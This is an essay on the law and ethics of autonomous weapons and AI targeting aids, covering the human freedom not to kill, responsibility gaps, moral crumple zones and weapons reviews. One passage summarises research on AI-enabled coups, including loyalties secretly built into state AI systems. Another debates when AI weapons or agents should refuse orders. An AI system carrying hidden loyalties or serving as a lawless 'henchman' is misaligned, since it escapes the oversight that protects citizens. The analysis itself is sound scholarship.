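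Bassok's account fits a gunner who receives a set of coordinates, but many orders leave more for the recipient to decide. A captain whose colonel has told him to hold a crossroads must still decide whether an approaching lorry carries soldiers or farm workers. Raz also accepted that an exclusionary reason excludes only some considerations. Jeremy's orders may stop him from weighing the tradesman's interests, but not from braking when a child runs in front of the van. IHL similarly requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A soldier can follow that rule without feeling anything. So he keeps some discretion at the last minute, when Lieblich and Benvenisti say it matters.

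Bassok also assumes that a commander has exercised the discretion the order takes away from the soldier. That may be true when the commander has planned a raid that morning against a house she has studied. If she launches a weapon to search an area for six hours, she can't have considered the particular people it will find, and nobody else has either.

Emotion may not make much difference in practice. Most of the men at Krucha fired despite their disgust, and a soldier who fires at coordinates has less to disgust him. The main difference between him and an autonomous weapon is that he could refuse if someone showed him the people he was about to kill.

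### The freedom not to kill

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will follow IHL at least as well as people do, but still object to the weapons. They start from the fact that IHL permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never requires it, so a soldier with an enemy in his sights may lawfully hold fire. An autonomous weapon, as they describe it, uses force whenever the law allows. Neither the person who deploys it nor the person facing it can reasonably believe, once it is deployed, that it might hold fire in such a case.

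They think this loss of choice violates human dignity, which depends partly on people's ability to shape their own lives. They also think it contradicts the spirit of IHL, which tolerates killing as a compromise with a bad situation and doesn't encourage anyone to attack every lawful target, as a force of autonomous weapons might.

Their main illustration comes from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed a running man at a hundred yards, but he said he also held back partly because he had come to shoot at Fascists, and a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

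Another of Walzer's stories is harder for them. At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, some British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring day so much that he hadn't noticed he was exposed. They argued about whether to shoot him, then scared him away instead. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

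Heller sides with the sergeant. The German had trained to kill and would do so later if he lived. As far as the British knew, he might have gone on to execute prisoners or murder Jews. Heller adds that an army can tolerate mercy only while it is rare. If enough soldiers refused to shoot, their side would lose, and it might be the side defending itself against aggression.

The sergeant's complaint shows that sparing an enemy may endanger the soldier's comrades, but it doesn't follow that soldiers should always shoot. Orwell gave up very little by not firing, since he would probably have missed, and a person on the spot can take such things into account. Heller guesses at what the German did next, but the German might instead have surrendered the following week.

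Heller also thinks mercy is too rare to matter. Soldiers now do most of their killing from far away, with bombs from 25,000 feet or rockets from 50 miles, and he says that even a drone operator sees little more than moving smudges. He is right about bombs and rockets, but a pilot who steers a small drone into a trench through its camera may see the face of a man there. Heller also cites statistics from Vietnam suggesting that about 90 percent of soldiers shoot at the enemy in combat. The figure resembles Grossman's, but even if it is accurate, it doesn't help Heller, because a soldier who fires in battle may still hold his fire when he catches a man in the bath.

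Heller's argument about civilians is better. Compassion can't save someone whom a soldier has mistaken for a fighter. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. If either estimate is right, a weapon that identified people more accurately could save many of these civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that weapons which greatly reduced suffering might outweigh their objection, but they don't say how large the reduction would have to be, which an army would need to know.

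### A weapon programmed to spare

Shany and Shereshevsky also accept that their argument would weaken if engineers built a weapon that sometimes held its fire where the law allowed it to shoot. They see few signs that states plan to develop one. But rules of engagement already restrain human soldiers in this way, and a commander could set similar limits for a weapon, such as not firing at anyone who isn't carrying a gun or anyone moving away from the front. If its sensors were good enough, the weapon might follow these limits more reliably than a frightened young soldier. Whether an autonomous weapon fires whenever the law allows therefore depends on how people set it.

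Even so, such a weapon would not do what Orwell did. Its designers could list unarmed men, sleeping men and men in the bath as people to spare, but they would probably not think to include a man holding up his trousers. If they did, and the enemy found out, messengers would hold up their trousers as they ran along the parapet to avoid being shot. Nobody could have exploited Orwell's mercy in this way, because nobody could have predicted it.

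Shany and Shereshevsky value this unpredictability for its own sake. They say that even a soldier who spares someone on a whim keeps the outcome open and gives the people he targets some hope. But engineers could make a weapon hold its fire at random once in every hundred attacks. Its victims could then always hope, but hardly anyone would think this restored their dignity. Orwell's restraint seems valuable because he saw a reason not to kill and acted on it. The messenger he spared may never have known that anyone had him in range, so hope can't have helped him much. Heller quotes the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the aircraft's commander might in principle show mercy.

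Shany and Shereshevsky's treatment of decision-support systems has a similar problem. They don't extend their argument to these systems because an operator can still formally say no, even if automation bias makes her unlikely to. They defend this standard by pointing out that courts hold soldiers criminally responsible for what they do under heavy pressure. But an analyst who has 20 seconds for each name can also formally say no, and so can an operator who presses the button by reflex. If that is enough, an army could meet the objection to autonomous weapons by adding an approval button. Even if this standard is fair for deciding whether to punish an operator, it may do very little to protect the people she targets.

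### Whether software can apply the law of war

Shany and Shereshevsky were willing to assume that a machine could follow IHL as well as a person, but Kalpouzos doubts it. He thinks armies use technology to rise above their enemies, by killing from a distance and by feeling more civilised. They also use it to try to rise above themselves, because they see human beings as the cause of inhumanity in war and hope to make war more humane by removing them. He argues that lawyers encourage this when they treat the law as a kind of logic that software could apply.

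He calls instead for a law of war that includes subjectivity, emotion and imagination, and depends on "situated judgement". He draws on a long-standing philosophical criticism of artificial intelligence. On this view, machines' intelligence is impoverished, partly because they have no bodies, and this should worry people more than the prospect of machines knowing everything.

The argument is that software can apply only a thin version of the law. To apply a rule of war, someone must first recognise what is going on, and people do this partly through their bodies, their feelings and their experience of living among others, none of which software has.

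Suppose a woman walks slowly towards a checkpoint, holding a bundle against her chest. A soldier with a baby at home may recognise at once that she is holding it the way people hold a baby. This is situated judgement at its best, and it is hard to see how anyone could have written a rule for it beforehand.

But engineers can now train software on examples instead of writing a rule for each situation, and this software can often describe in detail what is happening in a photograph. A machine might therefore learn to follow a law that nobody can write down as code. Describing a photograph doesn't prove that the software understands the scene as the soldier does, or that it would work in smoke and under attack.

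This objection does not affect another of Kalpouzos's claims, that the law of war assumes a soldier keeps his individual sense of humanity even while he puts his life at the service of the collective. Otherwise, punishing him for a war crime would make no sense. Kalpouzos also calls this assumption a fiction, but nobody can apply even that fiction to a machine, however well the machine recognises a baby.

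Heller replies that critics compare autonomous weapons with a person who doesn't exist, one who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his anger and fear. Psychological research has found that people stereotype, cling to their first estimate, and make worse decisions when they are tired or frightened. At the checkpoint, a soldier who lost a friend to a suicide bomber last week may mistake what the woman is carrying for a bomb.

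Heller therefore wants to compare weapons with soldiers as they are. In 2022 he and Lena Trabucco proposed assessing what each can do now, comparing them in specific combat situations, and forecasting how both will improve. Heller (2025) applies this approach in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to the scholars Elke Schwarz, Neil Renic and Marta Bo. Under it, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of fighting only if the state proves that the weapon can comply with IHL there at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that in dense cities they may take decades to meet it, or never do so.

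Heller also argues that applying IHL requires less understanding than critics suppose. Much of the law sorts people and things into one of two categories, such as combatant or civilian, usually based on what soldiers can see. A man who wants to surrender, for example, has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller calls this the law's "machine logic" and thinks that frightened soldiers can obey the law only because it is so simple.

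This describes a war between uniformed armies well. It works less well where fighters dress like civilians and attackers have to infer from people's behaviour whether they are taking part in the fighting. Heller concedes that some of these cases, such as two boys playing with toy guns, need human judgement. Proportionality can't be judged by telling visibly different things apart either, since no camera can show whether four deaths are too many for destroying a radio mast. The machine logic therefore applies much better to telling a tank from a pickup truck than to the decisions critics most want a person to make.

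### Training soldiers and training weapons

Schwarz, Renic and Bo also objected that developers build and test autonomous weapons on limited data, some of it artificial, so good test results may not carry over to a real battlefield. Heller answers that soldiers have the same problem, because no army can rehearse every situation or expose its recruits to a realistic fear of death. Weapons can go through far more exercises because, unlike soldiers, they don't need food, sleep or home leave. Their exercises can also be more realistic, since noise, heat and fear don't affect their decisions.

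Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, compares autonomous weapons with soldiers. A commander never knows exactly what each of his soldiers will do. He trusts them because the army has trained them to follow the law and because their officers have watched them do it. Corn argues that a commander would need similar confidence in an autonomous weapon, and that this confidence would have to come mostly from testing the weapon before the army adopted it.

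The comparison is fair, but realistic testing means something different for a machine. Fear may not affect it, but false markings on enemy trucks or jamming of its sensors will, and test designers have to anticipate those tricks. Heller offers no data on how well tests of autonomous weapons predict their performance in combat. He relies on common sense and on evidence that scientists have reduced bias in non-military software.

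Soldiers also make different mistakes, whereas a thousand weapons with the same software are likely to make the same one and repeat it until someone notices. Engineers may then be able to correct all the weapons with one update, while an army would have to retrain its soldiers one by one. An army that compares only average error rates will miss both effects.

Heller calls his view a prediction that could turn out to be false, and complains that his critics' belief in human superiority can't be tested. This is a fair criticism of anyone who simply assumes that people fight more humanely. But neither Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument nor Shany and Shereshevsky's depends on a prediction about casualties. Heller's answer to such arguments is that it is morally wrong to reject a weapon merely to keep a person at the trigger if the weapon would kill fewer civilians. Someone who agrees with him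 can still ask who will give the weapon its orders.

### Soldiers who will not fire on their own people

A weapon that follows IHL faithfully abroad could still be dangerous at home. A ruler who wants to use force against his own people needs many others to carry it out, and they may refuse. In February 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment in Petrograd fired on demonstrators on a Sunday and mutinied the next day. Much of the garrison joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. In August 1991, a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

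A single refusal is often not enough to stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A court-martial sent him to prison, his army went in under other officers, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. Still, the Chinese leaders had to find those officers, and they couldn't know in advance how many others would refuse.

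Ghiotto (2024), in *(Un)lawful Orders*, imagines an American president who refuses to leave office after losing his court challenges to the election result. As protests grow, he declares an insurgency, blames it on his political opponent, and decides that military action is necessary. Ghiotto asks whether he could order SEAL Team 6, a Navy special forces unit, to assassinate the opponent. Whatever the legal answer, the order would have to pass through officers who could refuse it and a team whose members could warn somebody, whereas sending an autonomous drone might require only a technician.

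In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and that advanced AI could replace both. They also warn that someone might secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that appear to serve the state. Their argument is about future systems. No government could now replace its whole army with machines, and a force that needs mechanics, fuel drivers and programmers still depends on people who can stop work. But a ruler may not need to replace everyone. In Petrograd, the tsar would have needed only enough machines to hold the streets after the Volynsky regiment mutinied.

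Heller accepts a related objection, that a democracy's leaders will find it easier to go to war if the country can fight without losing its own soldiers. He considers this the most persuasive argument against autonomous weapons, although he notes that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

### Whether a weapon should refuse

If soldiers' refusals protect people from their rulers, engineers could try to build refusal into machines. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. They call loyal but lawless agents "AI henchmen" and worry especially about governments using them. Heller reports that several roboticists think engineers could program weapons with basic rules of IHL that no commander could override. Such a weapon would not attack anyone it had classified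 as a civilian. Heller thinks this would improve on human soldiers, who he believes are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them.

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether a future robot should refuse an order, for example because the order appears manifestly unlawful, breaks IHL in some other way, breaches the rules of engagement, or even seems immoral. They also ask whether a robot could give an order to a human combatant, which would put the person in the automaton's position.

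Some of these grounds for refusal are much harder to build into a machine than others. A weapon needs only a list and a map to refuse to fire at the coordinates of a known hospital. To refuse a disproportionate attack, it would have to weigh expected deaths against military advantage, which is the judgement critics say it lacks. Rules of engagement change, so a weapon with an outdated version could disobey a lawful order. A weapon that refused immoral orders would probably apply its manufacturer's moral standards, and few voters would want a company to decide which wars their country could use its weapons in.

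Mistaken refusals can also kill people. If a ship's defences classify an incoming missile as an airliner and hold fire, the crew may die. An enemy who learns what a weapon will not attack can imitate it, for instance by moving ammunition in ambulances. And while an officer can ask a soldier why he wrongly refused an order and send someone else, the army may have no replacement if every copy of a weapon wrongly holds fire for the same reason.

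These dangers are a good reason to keep the grounds for refusal narrow, but they don't justify a weapon that obeys every order. An army could limit automatic refusals to orders that are illegal in almost any circumstances, such as firing on an unarmed crowd, and have the weapon refer doubtful cases to a person. The weapon could still make mistakes, because it would have to recognise that the crowd was unarmed. But in most offensive operations, an attack that a weapon wrongly refuses can go ahead later, after someone has checked.

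Programmed refusal protects people from a ruler only if he can't switch it off. Ronald Arkin, one of the roboticists Heller cites, proposed in 2009 that changing a weapon's built-in legal rules should require two keys. Like the two keys of an American missile crew, this requirement would stop a rogue officer but not a president. If the president appoints both of Arkin's key holders, he can replace them until he finds two who will agree to the change.

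## Who is responsible when the operator had little real choice

An autonomous weapon can't stand trial or pay compensation. When one kills the wrong people, or an operator kills them on a machine's advice, somebody has to decide who should answer for the deaths. That can mean deciding who caused them, who deserves blame, or whom a court could convict.

A person helps cause a death if it would not have happened without his actions. He deserves blame if he also knew, or should have known, what he was doing, and could have acted otherwise. He is criminally liable only if the law makes his conduct a crime and he had the state of mind the law requires. The captain of the USS Vincennes helped cause the deaths on Iran Air Flight 655, but people still dispute how much blame he deserves, because his crew had misinformed him. The Navy prosecuted nobody and later gave him a medal for his time in command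 of the ship. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The machine has its reasons. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who should answer for this war crime, and considered three candidates:

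- The programmers may have warned the army that the system would sometimes choose the wrong target. If it learns from experience, they also couldn't have predicted what it would do.
- The commander sent the aircraft but didn't choose the target. The more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame him for its decisions.
- The machine made the choice, but Sparrow doubted that anyone could punish a machine, since punishment has to make the offender suffer.

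Sparrow concluded that none of these is satisfactory. He also held that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he thought it unethical to send such weapons to war. He compared them with child soldiers, who aren't fully under their commanders' control but are too young to be held responsible themselves. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to hold responsible a responsibility gap.

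The argument needs a weapon independent enough to relieve people of blame, but not enough like a person to deserve blame itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to Sparrow's article in the same journal, argues that this combination is incoherent because something that makes genuine decisions should answer for them. Existing weapons don't obviously make such decisions. If a radar-hunting Harpy drone destroys a civilian weather radar, the natural person to blame is whoever launched the drone within range of it.

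Even a weapon without a mind of its own can create a responsibility gap, because software trained on examples can fail in ways that neither its makers nor its users expected. Each of them can then truthfully say that they didn't foresee the result.

Sometimes nobody is to blame for a death caused by an ordinary weapon either. A shell with a faulty fuse may land on a farmhouse even though the factory and the gun crew were careful. If a just war required someone to blame for every death, no war could be just. Sparrow could reply that the officer who ordered the shelling knew that shells sometimes go astray and accepted the risk. That is a good answer, but it also applies to a commander who launches an autonomous weapon knowing how often it makes mistakes.

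### Commanders, makers and states

Some philosophers compare the weapon to a bridge. A regulator decides how often a structure may fail, and an engineer who meets that standard isn't to blame for a rare collapse, but one who used substandard steel is. For weapons, a government would set a maximum acceptable error rate. The maker would be responsible for a weapon that exceeded it, and a commander would be responsible for using a weapon in conditions it hadn't been tested for. This approach covers many cases, but victims of an error within the limit can blame only the officials who set that limit. Armies also have an interest in a high limit.

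Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer. A general could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robots did, which would give him a strong reason to test them properly. But agreeing to take the consequences is different from deserving blame. If the general took every reasonable care and a robot still killed a family, his resignation might satisfy the public, but it would not make him guilty.

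Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) also places responsibility before the attack, but ties it to what the commander knew. Its conditions for blame are close to those above, so a commander who couldn't have foreseen an outcome doesn't deserve blame for it. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the instructions patients write for a time when they can no longer make medical decisions. Commanders would work with a weapon in simulations and exercises, then record in the directive what it may do. If the weapon reacts in milliseconds, they could slow the simulation down until they could follow each step.

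This would make it much harder for a commander to claim that he didn't know what the weapon might do. It would also help with what Saxon considers the most serious problem, the speed of autonomous weapons rather than their autonomy. But Devitt leaves open whether anyone can predict such weapons well enough, and a commander can't foresee something that never happened in the simulator.

States are the easiest to hold to account. A state is legally responsible for its armed forces' violations of international humanitarian law and may owe compensation. The victims' side must prove a violation, but not which officer was at fault. A reasonable mistake about a target may not count as a violation, however, and the families of the dead may want more than money.

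### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the public often blames the person at the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents and their media coverage. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone "who had limited control" over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but Memex, a newspaper columnist's blog, quotes Elish as saying that the moral crumple zone "protects the integrity of the technological system", while the operator takes the blame. The blog's examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, an Air France crash and a fatal collision involving an Uber test car.

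At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve was stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling water, which was a mistake but made sense given the information they had.

The Uber case is less clear. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the software had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and they criticised Uber's safety management. But they found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame, but an operator who is partly at fault can still serve as a crumple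 zone if blaming her lets everyone else avoid responsibility.

The accidents Elish studied were civilian, but the idea applies easily to weapons. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had learned to trust the automatic settings, and an inquiry that blamed only the crews would have overlooked the responsibility of those who taught them to do so.

In a responsibility gap, nobody takes the blame for a wrongful death, whereas in a moral crumple zone, one person takes far more of it than she deserves. Trying to fix one can produce the other. An army worried about a gap might require an operator to approve every target, but give her only 20 seconds for each. Her name would always be in the log, even though she had the least power to change the result. If a court then acquits her because she had no real choice, and nobody investigates the officers who set the pace, the responsibility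 gap returns.

How responsible an operator feels does not predict how responsible others will hold her. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't blame me* that people overseeing a simulated delivery drone felt less responsible for a crash if the software had left them only one option. An investigator may still see only that they selected that option.

### One mistaken strike in criminal law

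Suppose targeting software classifies a man as the commander of a rocket unit, with 94 percent confidence. An operator looks at the screen for 20 seconds and approves a strike on his house. The strike kills the man, who was a schoolteacher who had bought a second-hand phone from a fighter.

The operator helped to cause the man's death, as did the people who wrote the software, put his name on the list and dropped the bomb. Whether she committed a war crime depends mainly on her intent, because the Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. She meant to kill him, but believed he was a fighter. The defence of superior orders doesn't apply, because her commander left the decision to her.

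Her defence is mistake of fact. Article 32 of the statute allows this defence if the mistake means the accused lacked the state of mind the crime requires, and hers does. The article doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable, so even a careless operator can use the defence, although judges may not believe someone who claims an absurd mistake. She may well have broken the duty to take precautions, but the statute doesn't make that a crime by itself.

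Recklessness would make her position worse. Suppose the file also contained a school timetable with the man's name on it, and she noticed it but approved the strike because her shift was ending. She would then have known of a serious risk that he was a civilian and ignored it. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo, and held that a reckless attack on civilians counts as a wilful one. A court that followed this ruling could convict her. The International Criminal Court probably wouldn't, because its appeal judges held in 2014, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, that an accused person must have foreseen the consequence as virtually certain.

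Responsibility is harder to assign when the error rate is known. Suppose the army has found that 10 percent of the names are wrong, the rate that sources reported for Lavender. The operator then knows that any given man has roughly a one in ten chance of being a civilian. A commander who approves a list of 1,000 names can be practically certain that about 100 are wrong, though he doesn't know which. A prosecutor could argue that the commander therefore knew his forces would attack civilians. The commander's lawyers would answer that he aimed every attack at a fighter and accepted some mistakes, as all commanders do. No international court appears to have decided such a case.

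Command responsibility makes commanders liable for failing to control their forces. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a court can convict a commander if his subordinates committed a crime, he knew or should have known about it, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Software can't commit a crime, so the commander can be convicted only if the operator committed one. If an honest mistake clears the operator, the commander can't be convicted on this charge, even if he knew that she and her colleagues barely looked at the evidence.

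The commander could still be guilty as a perpetrator in his own right if he knew that the man was a teacher and left the name on the list anyway. The statute covers someone who commits a crime through another person, whether or not that person is guilty. The court could then convict the commander and acquit the operator, which seems right.

Developers are the hardest to convict. Under the statute, someone who helps with a war crime is guilty only if he acts for the purpose of making it easier, and an engineer who tested the software badly had no such purpose. A civil lawsuit may also fail, because American law often protects a military contractor who built what the government specified and warned it of the dangers he knew about.

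On the original facts, probably nobody is guilty of a war crime. National military law can punish lesser faults, such as neglect of duty, but these may not lead to a trial. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building the Taliban had seized. At one point the aircraft's targeting system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept attacking the hospital. The Pentagon's investigation found violations of the law of armed conflict, but the general who presented it said they weren't war crimes because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, and none faced criminal charges.

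Even lesser charges can create a moral crumple zone. A log would show that the operator approved the strike on the teacher after 20 seconds. But the 20-second limit may have come out of months of staff meetings, and a prosecutor would find it much harder to attribute that decision to anyone.

### Measuring an operator's influence

Responsibility would be easier to divide if an investigator could measure how much an operator contributed. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes such a measure and applies it to a simplified autonomous weapon. It distinguishes role responsibility, the duties an operator has, from causal responsibility, how much she actually affects the outcome. An army can assign an operator full role responsibility even when she has almost no effect on the outcome.

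Their measure uses entropy, which is a way of expressing uncertainty as a number. The result of tossing a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, because everyone knows how it will land. The operator's share of causal responsibility is

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

Here Z is the outcome (attack or no attack), Y is what the automation contributes, and H is entropy. The denominator is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the automation did, which must come from the operator.

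Suppose the software recommends an attack in half of all cases and advises against one in the other half. An operator who always agrees scores 0, because her decision is certain once the advice is known. If she instead reverses the advice at random in 10 percent of cases, attacks still occur half the time, so the total uncertainty about her decision is one bit. The uncertainty left once the advice is known is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits, and she scores 0.47.

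To see what the score leaves out, suppose also that 90 percent of the software's advice is right, whether it recommends attacking or not.

| What the operator does | Score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 0 | 90% |
| Reverses it at random in 10% of cases | 0.47 | 82% |
| Reverses it only when it is wrong | 0.47 | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 10% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |

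An operator who catches every mistake gets the same score as one who interferes at random, and an operator who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest score. The measure therefore shows how much influence an operator has, but not whether she uses it well. A low score would also make a bad legal defence, because an operator who approves everything without looking scores 0, and a court that excused her for it would be rewarding her for not checking.

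The measure is more useful for examining a system before an army buys it. Douer and Meyer modelled a perfectly rational operator who can always override a weapon's classification of targets. Her share of responsibility depends largely on how well she distinguishes targets from other things compared with the machine. If the machine is more than twice as good at this, on the scale they use, her share falls below 20 percent, and if it is three times as good, her share is close to zero. They conclude that requiring a human "in the loop" can be misleading, because she may add almost nothing.

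The operator's share of responsibility rises if she and the designers disagree about which mistakes matter most. In one comparison, with a machine three times as good as the operator, disagreement raised her share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. If she thinks killing a civilian is a far worse mistake than the designers thought it was, she has good reason to distrust the machine's recommendations, however accurate its sensors are.

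The model also gives the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only veto it. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that this result depends on ignoring time. An operator with four seconds to stop an attack is in a much weaker position than one whose weapon can't attack until she approves.

### What happened when people used the advice

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on 60 students. Each student played a factory inspector who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified the item. The task was easy for half the students and hard for the other half, and every student worked with both an accurate and a less accurate machine.

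| Student's task | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when students with the hard task used the accurate machine. Those students had nearly four times as much influence as the model predicted. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. A second experiment repeated this combination with 30 students and found that they had a 43 percent share of the influence, while the model again predicted 12 percent. This is evidence that more human influence can lead to worse decisions.

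It doesn't follow that targeting officers overrule their software too often. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, and lost a point or two for each mistake. An officer who bombs a house may never find out who was inside. In Holbrook and colleagues' simulated-drone experiments, participants got no such feedback and deferred to worthless advice most of the time.

An average over many trials also can't show who was responsible for a particular strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds two measures for a single past event. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person's own observations rather than from the machine. The other compares the expected value of the person's action with that of the best available choice, using only what the person knew at the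 time.

In Douer and Meyer's example, a machine raises an alarm. The chance of a real threat is 72 percent based on the alarm alone, but only 1 percent based on the operator's own observation. A rational operator who combines the two arrives at 8 percent and rejects the alarm. The threat turns out to be real, but Douer and Meyer calculate that the operator supplied 79 percent of the information and that the decision was entirely reasonable.

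This comes much closer to what a court would want to know, because it separates a bad decision from bad luck. But the calculation requires a number for each outcome, including how bad it is to kill a civilian, and whoever chooses the numbers largely decides what counts as reasonable. Even the scale of the numbers changes the result. If an operator's choice is worth a quarter of a point less than the best one, the formula rates it about 78 percent reasonable, but multiplying every value by ten lowers the rating to about 8 percent.

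*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) offers another way to assign blame for a particular outcome, by measuring how much someone's action changed the probability of a bad result compared with an alternative action. It also takes into account what each party could have known. An operator who approves everything has no influence on average, but she can still be blamed under this approach because her approval is compared with what would have happened if she had checked. An investigator would still have to decide which alternative was realistic. The operator who approved the strike on the teacher could have got another hour of drone video only if her commander had agreed to it.

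## What law and policy require of the people involved

A commander who refuses an operator another hour of drone video may be breaking the law. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol of 1977 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This covers the commander who limits the time for checking as well as the operator who approves the strike. The duty is harder to define when nobody approves the strike.

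Suppose a captain's scouts report an enemy armoured column somewhere along ten kilometres of road. She sends a loitering drone, which can circle for hours before it attacks. It carries four small missiles, and its software can recognise military vehicles. She tells it to attack any it finds in a set area around the road during the next two hours. She will not see a vehicle before the drone fires at it.

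### What the captain already has to do

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that IHL applies to this attack as it would to any other. Before she launches the drone, the captain must find out what she feasibly can about the traffic on the road, estimate how many civilians might die, and choose the time and weapon that will spare the most civilians.

Her information also goes out of date. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers the ten kilometres in 12 minutes, so the traffic there could change completely ten times in two hours. The scouts' report, which is good evidence about the first few minutes of the flight, is therefore poor evidence about the last few.

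The duty to call off an attack once "it becomes apparent" that it would break the rules on distinction or proportionality partly addresses this problem. But if the drone sends no pictures back, nothing can become apparent to the captain, and a lawyer could argue that the duty never arises. The protocol also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, so the better reading is that an attacker who could keep a video link and a way to call off the attack should do so. However, the protocol doesn't mention communication links, and the enemy may jam them.

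### Whether the law requires human judgement at all

Some lawyers hold that IHL requires no human judgement as such. On this view, the law sets standards for attacks and armies may choose how to meet them, so they have no legal reason to prefer a tired gunner to software that is better at distinguishing tanks from tractors. Türkiye took a position consistent with this view when the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons finished its work in September 2026. In a United Nations transcript of the session, its delegate says that the group's references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing IHL and don't require constant direct human control over a weapon.

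Opponents of this view point out that the law binds people. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* lists principles that the expert group had earlier considered as a possible basis for agreement. One was that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". Another was that human commanders and operators must apply the law through a responsible chain of command. The proportionality rule also supports their argument, because it depends on the attacker's expectations, which somebody has to form.

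But the captain can do that before launch. The treaty doesn't explicitly require her to look at each vehicle, and much depends on what counts as an attack. If the whole flight is one attack, a careful judgement at the start may cover all four missiles. If each missile begins a new attack, she must make four judgements, and she can't make the later ones without new information. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits both readings.

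An hour-long artillery barrage is usually one attack, and nobody expects the gunners to reconsider before every shell. But the gunners have chosen where the shells should land, whereas the drone searches for something to hit. The view that IHL requires no human judgement is therefore wrong about the decision to attack, though plausible about the moment of firing. It is unsettled how long a judgement remains valid after that decision.

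### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states that have joined it to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, cites the article as proof that weapons reviews are already a legal obligation. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, so the article does not bind them, but the American military reviews its weapons anyway as a matter of policy.

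Reviewers assess the weapon in its expected use, not each strike. The captain's drone might pass because an army can lawfully use it against tanks in a desert, even though releasing it over a market town would be unlawful. A useful review therefore comes with conditions, such as a maximum flight time or a ban on using the drone near roads full of civilian traffic. The protocol doesn't say how states should conduct reviews or require them to publish the results. Outsiders rarely learn whether the reviewers considered what an operator would see or how long she would have to decide.

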